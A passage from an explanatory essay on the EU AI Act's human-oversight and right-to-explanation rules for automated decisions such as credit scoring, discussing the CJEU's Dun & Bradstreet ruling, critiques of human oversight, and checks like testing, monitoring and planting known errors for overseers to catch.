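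The same amendments postponed these requirements. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the rules for Annex III systems would have applied from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Lenders therefore have more than a year before Article 14 applies to them.

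### A right to an explanation

Article 86, in the part of the Act on remedies, covers explanations for the people affected. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies only if the decision rests on the output of a high-risk system from Annex III, has legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's view, harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

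This is close to Buijsman's proposal, since the organisation has to explain the decision and the AI's part in it. The explanation then depends largely on what the overseer did. If the loan officer weighed the file herself, she can list the main elements of her decision. If she simply accepted a score of 0.30, the score was the main element, and the bank again has to explain its model.

The date the right takes effect is less clear. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium) gave it as 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes the postponement as covering the first three sections of Chapter III, whereas Article 86, which contains the right, is in Chapter IX. On that reading, the right is already in effect. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk,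 so an organisation might dispute whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

The European consumer organisation BEUC campaigned for Article 86 and argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the information must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects Article 86 to have a limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and the EU's data-protection regulation, the GDPR, already contains an equivalent right. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

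### The refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that older right on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal blog post. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had broken the GDPR by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court that had to enforce this decision then asked the Court of Justice what the company must tell her.

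According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. But "the mere communication of an algorithm" isn't a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.

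The words "actually applied" suggest that a plausible explanation isn't enough if the system worked differently, so a company that relies on LIME or SHAP may have to defend its explanation's faithfulness. The suggestion about different data resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed. A true counterfactual would meet the demand for faithfulness, but Günther and colleagues proved that it can still leave most of the model's behaviour undetermined.

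The ruling may be most useful for finding bad data. A customer with a good credit score who learns which records the company used can check whether they are hers and whether they are accurate. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law already gives people some rights to the kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision, including evidence that the data were wrong.

A company can't avoid the duty to explain just by calling its model a trade secret. It has to show the protected information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law can't exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule. The procedure isn't quick, however. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, the Viennese court referred its questions in February 2022 and waited three years for an answer.

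### Oversight as an excuse

Green (2022) argues that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do harm. He says people can't reliably do the checking that such rules expect, but their presence makes faulty systems look legitimate and shifts attention away from whether an agency should use them. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes his alternative, institutional oversight, which would require the institution to justify and evaluate the system, then submit it to democratic review and approval.

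The European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU watchdog, reaches a similar conclusion in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). One of the common but mistaken assumptions it lists is that a person can make up for a system's defects. This belief can discourage organisations from testing and repairing their systems. For example, IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. Its providers relied on oncologists to catch the errors, but many oncologists lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge its recommendations.

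Some overseers aren't free to disagree with the system they oversee. Poland's employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups. Its advisers could formally override the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, management targets rewarded the number of notices, and many employees processed them without a proper review. A better explanation of each case would have done little to help either group oversee the decisions.

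A study of about 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending suggests that an overseer's loyalties also affect oversight. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from one that wasn't. Participants showed no tendency to follow the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones, and they generally put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

The EDPS also lists the belief that explainable AI improves oversight as a mistaken assumption. It argues that explanations mostly clarify how a system handles routine cases and may not reveal that an unusual case is beyond the system's abilities. It cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants. They were significantly less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation, though the wrong recommendation itself probably caused some of the drop.

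The same paper still recommends that systems be explainable, preferably by using readable models, with LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals as an imperfect substitute. This isn't quite a contradiction, because an organisation can provide explanations as one source of information as long as it doesn't treat them as proof that oversight works.

### Other ways to check

Regulators could require organisations to show that errors are rare, or that people catch them, instead of requiring an explanation in every case. The main options find different kinds of error:

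| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing before use | How often the system, or people using it, go wrong | Which new case is wrong, and changes after the launch |
| Monitoring outcomes | Rising error rates and differences between groups | Mistakes whose results nobody sees |
| Verifying outputs | A wrong answer before it takes effect | Anything that people can't check independently |
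| Auditing overseers | Whether people catch errors | Errors unlike those in the audit |

Testing is the place to start, and Dell'Acqua's result shows that the test should include the people who use the software. An employer that tested only the software would have bought the more accurate system and made worse hiring decisions.

Monitoring continues after the launch, often by reviewing a sample of decisions. The EDPS warns that this comes too late to prevent the harm, and that people outside the sample get no protection. A purely random sample can also overlook small groups. Suppose that 2% of a bank's applicants belong to a group for which the model is wrong 30% of the time. Only 0.6% of all decisions are then mistakes about this group, so the chance that 100 randomly chosen files contain at least one is

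$$1 - (1 - 0.006)^{100} \approx 0.45$$

If the reviewers took 100 files from that group instead, they would expect about 30 mistakes. The EDPS therefore recommends using samples that represent different groups and checking more often where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

Afroogh and colleagues want verification to replace post-hoc explanation. Qualified experts would test and confirm a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify how well it performs, without making claims about its inner workings. This works well for a diagnosis that a laboratory test can confirm, but not for a prediction about a repayment due in five years.

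Audits of overseers can test whether they catch errors, a question that Article 14 leaves open. An external audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. Whether this reflects good oversight depends on whether the other 5% were the cases the system got wrong.

A better method is to plant known errors, as Mitchell and colleagues propose. Airport security similarly uses software to insert fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage and immediately tell screeners whether they spotted them. A bank could put files with deliberate errors into the loan officer's queue, as long as it made sure no real applicant was affected. It would need many files to get a precise estimate. If she caught 8 out of 20, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. With 400 planted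 files across a whole department, the margin of error would shrink to about five percentage points either way.

Organisations can also add a second overseer. If two overseers each caught 40% of errors independently, together they would catch 64%. The real gain would be smaller, because overseers who see the same recommendation are unlikely to be fully independent. The EDPS notes that overseers who work in parallel, without knowing each other's decisions, are less likely to influence one another than those who work in sequence.

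A bank could also use planted errors to test whether its explanations help officers catch them. It could show the explanations for a random half of the files with planted errors, then compare how many errors officers caught with and without explanations. A regulator could ask for the result before deciding whether to require the explanations.
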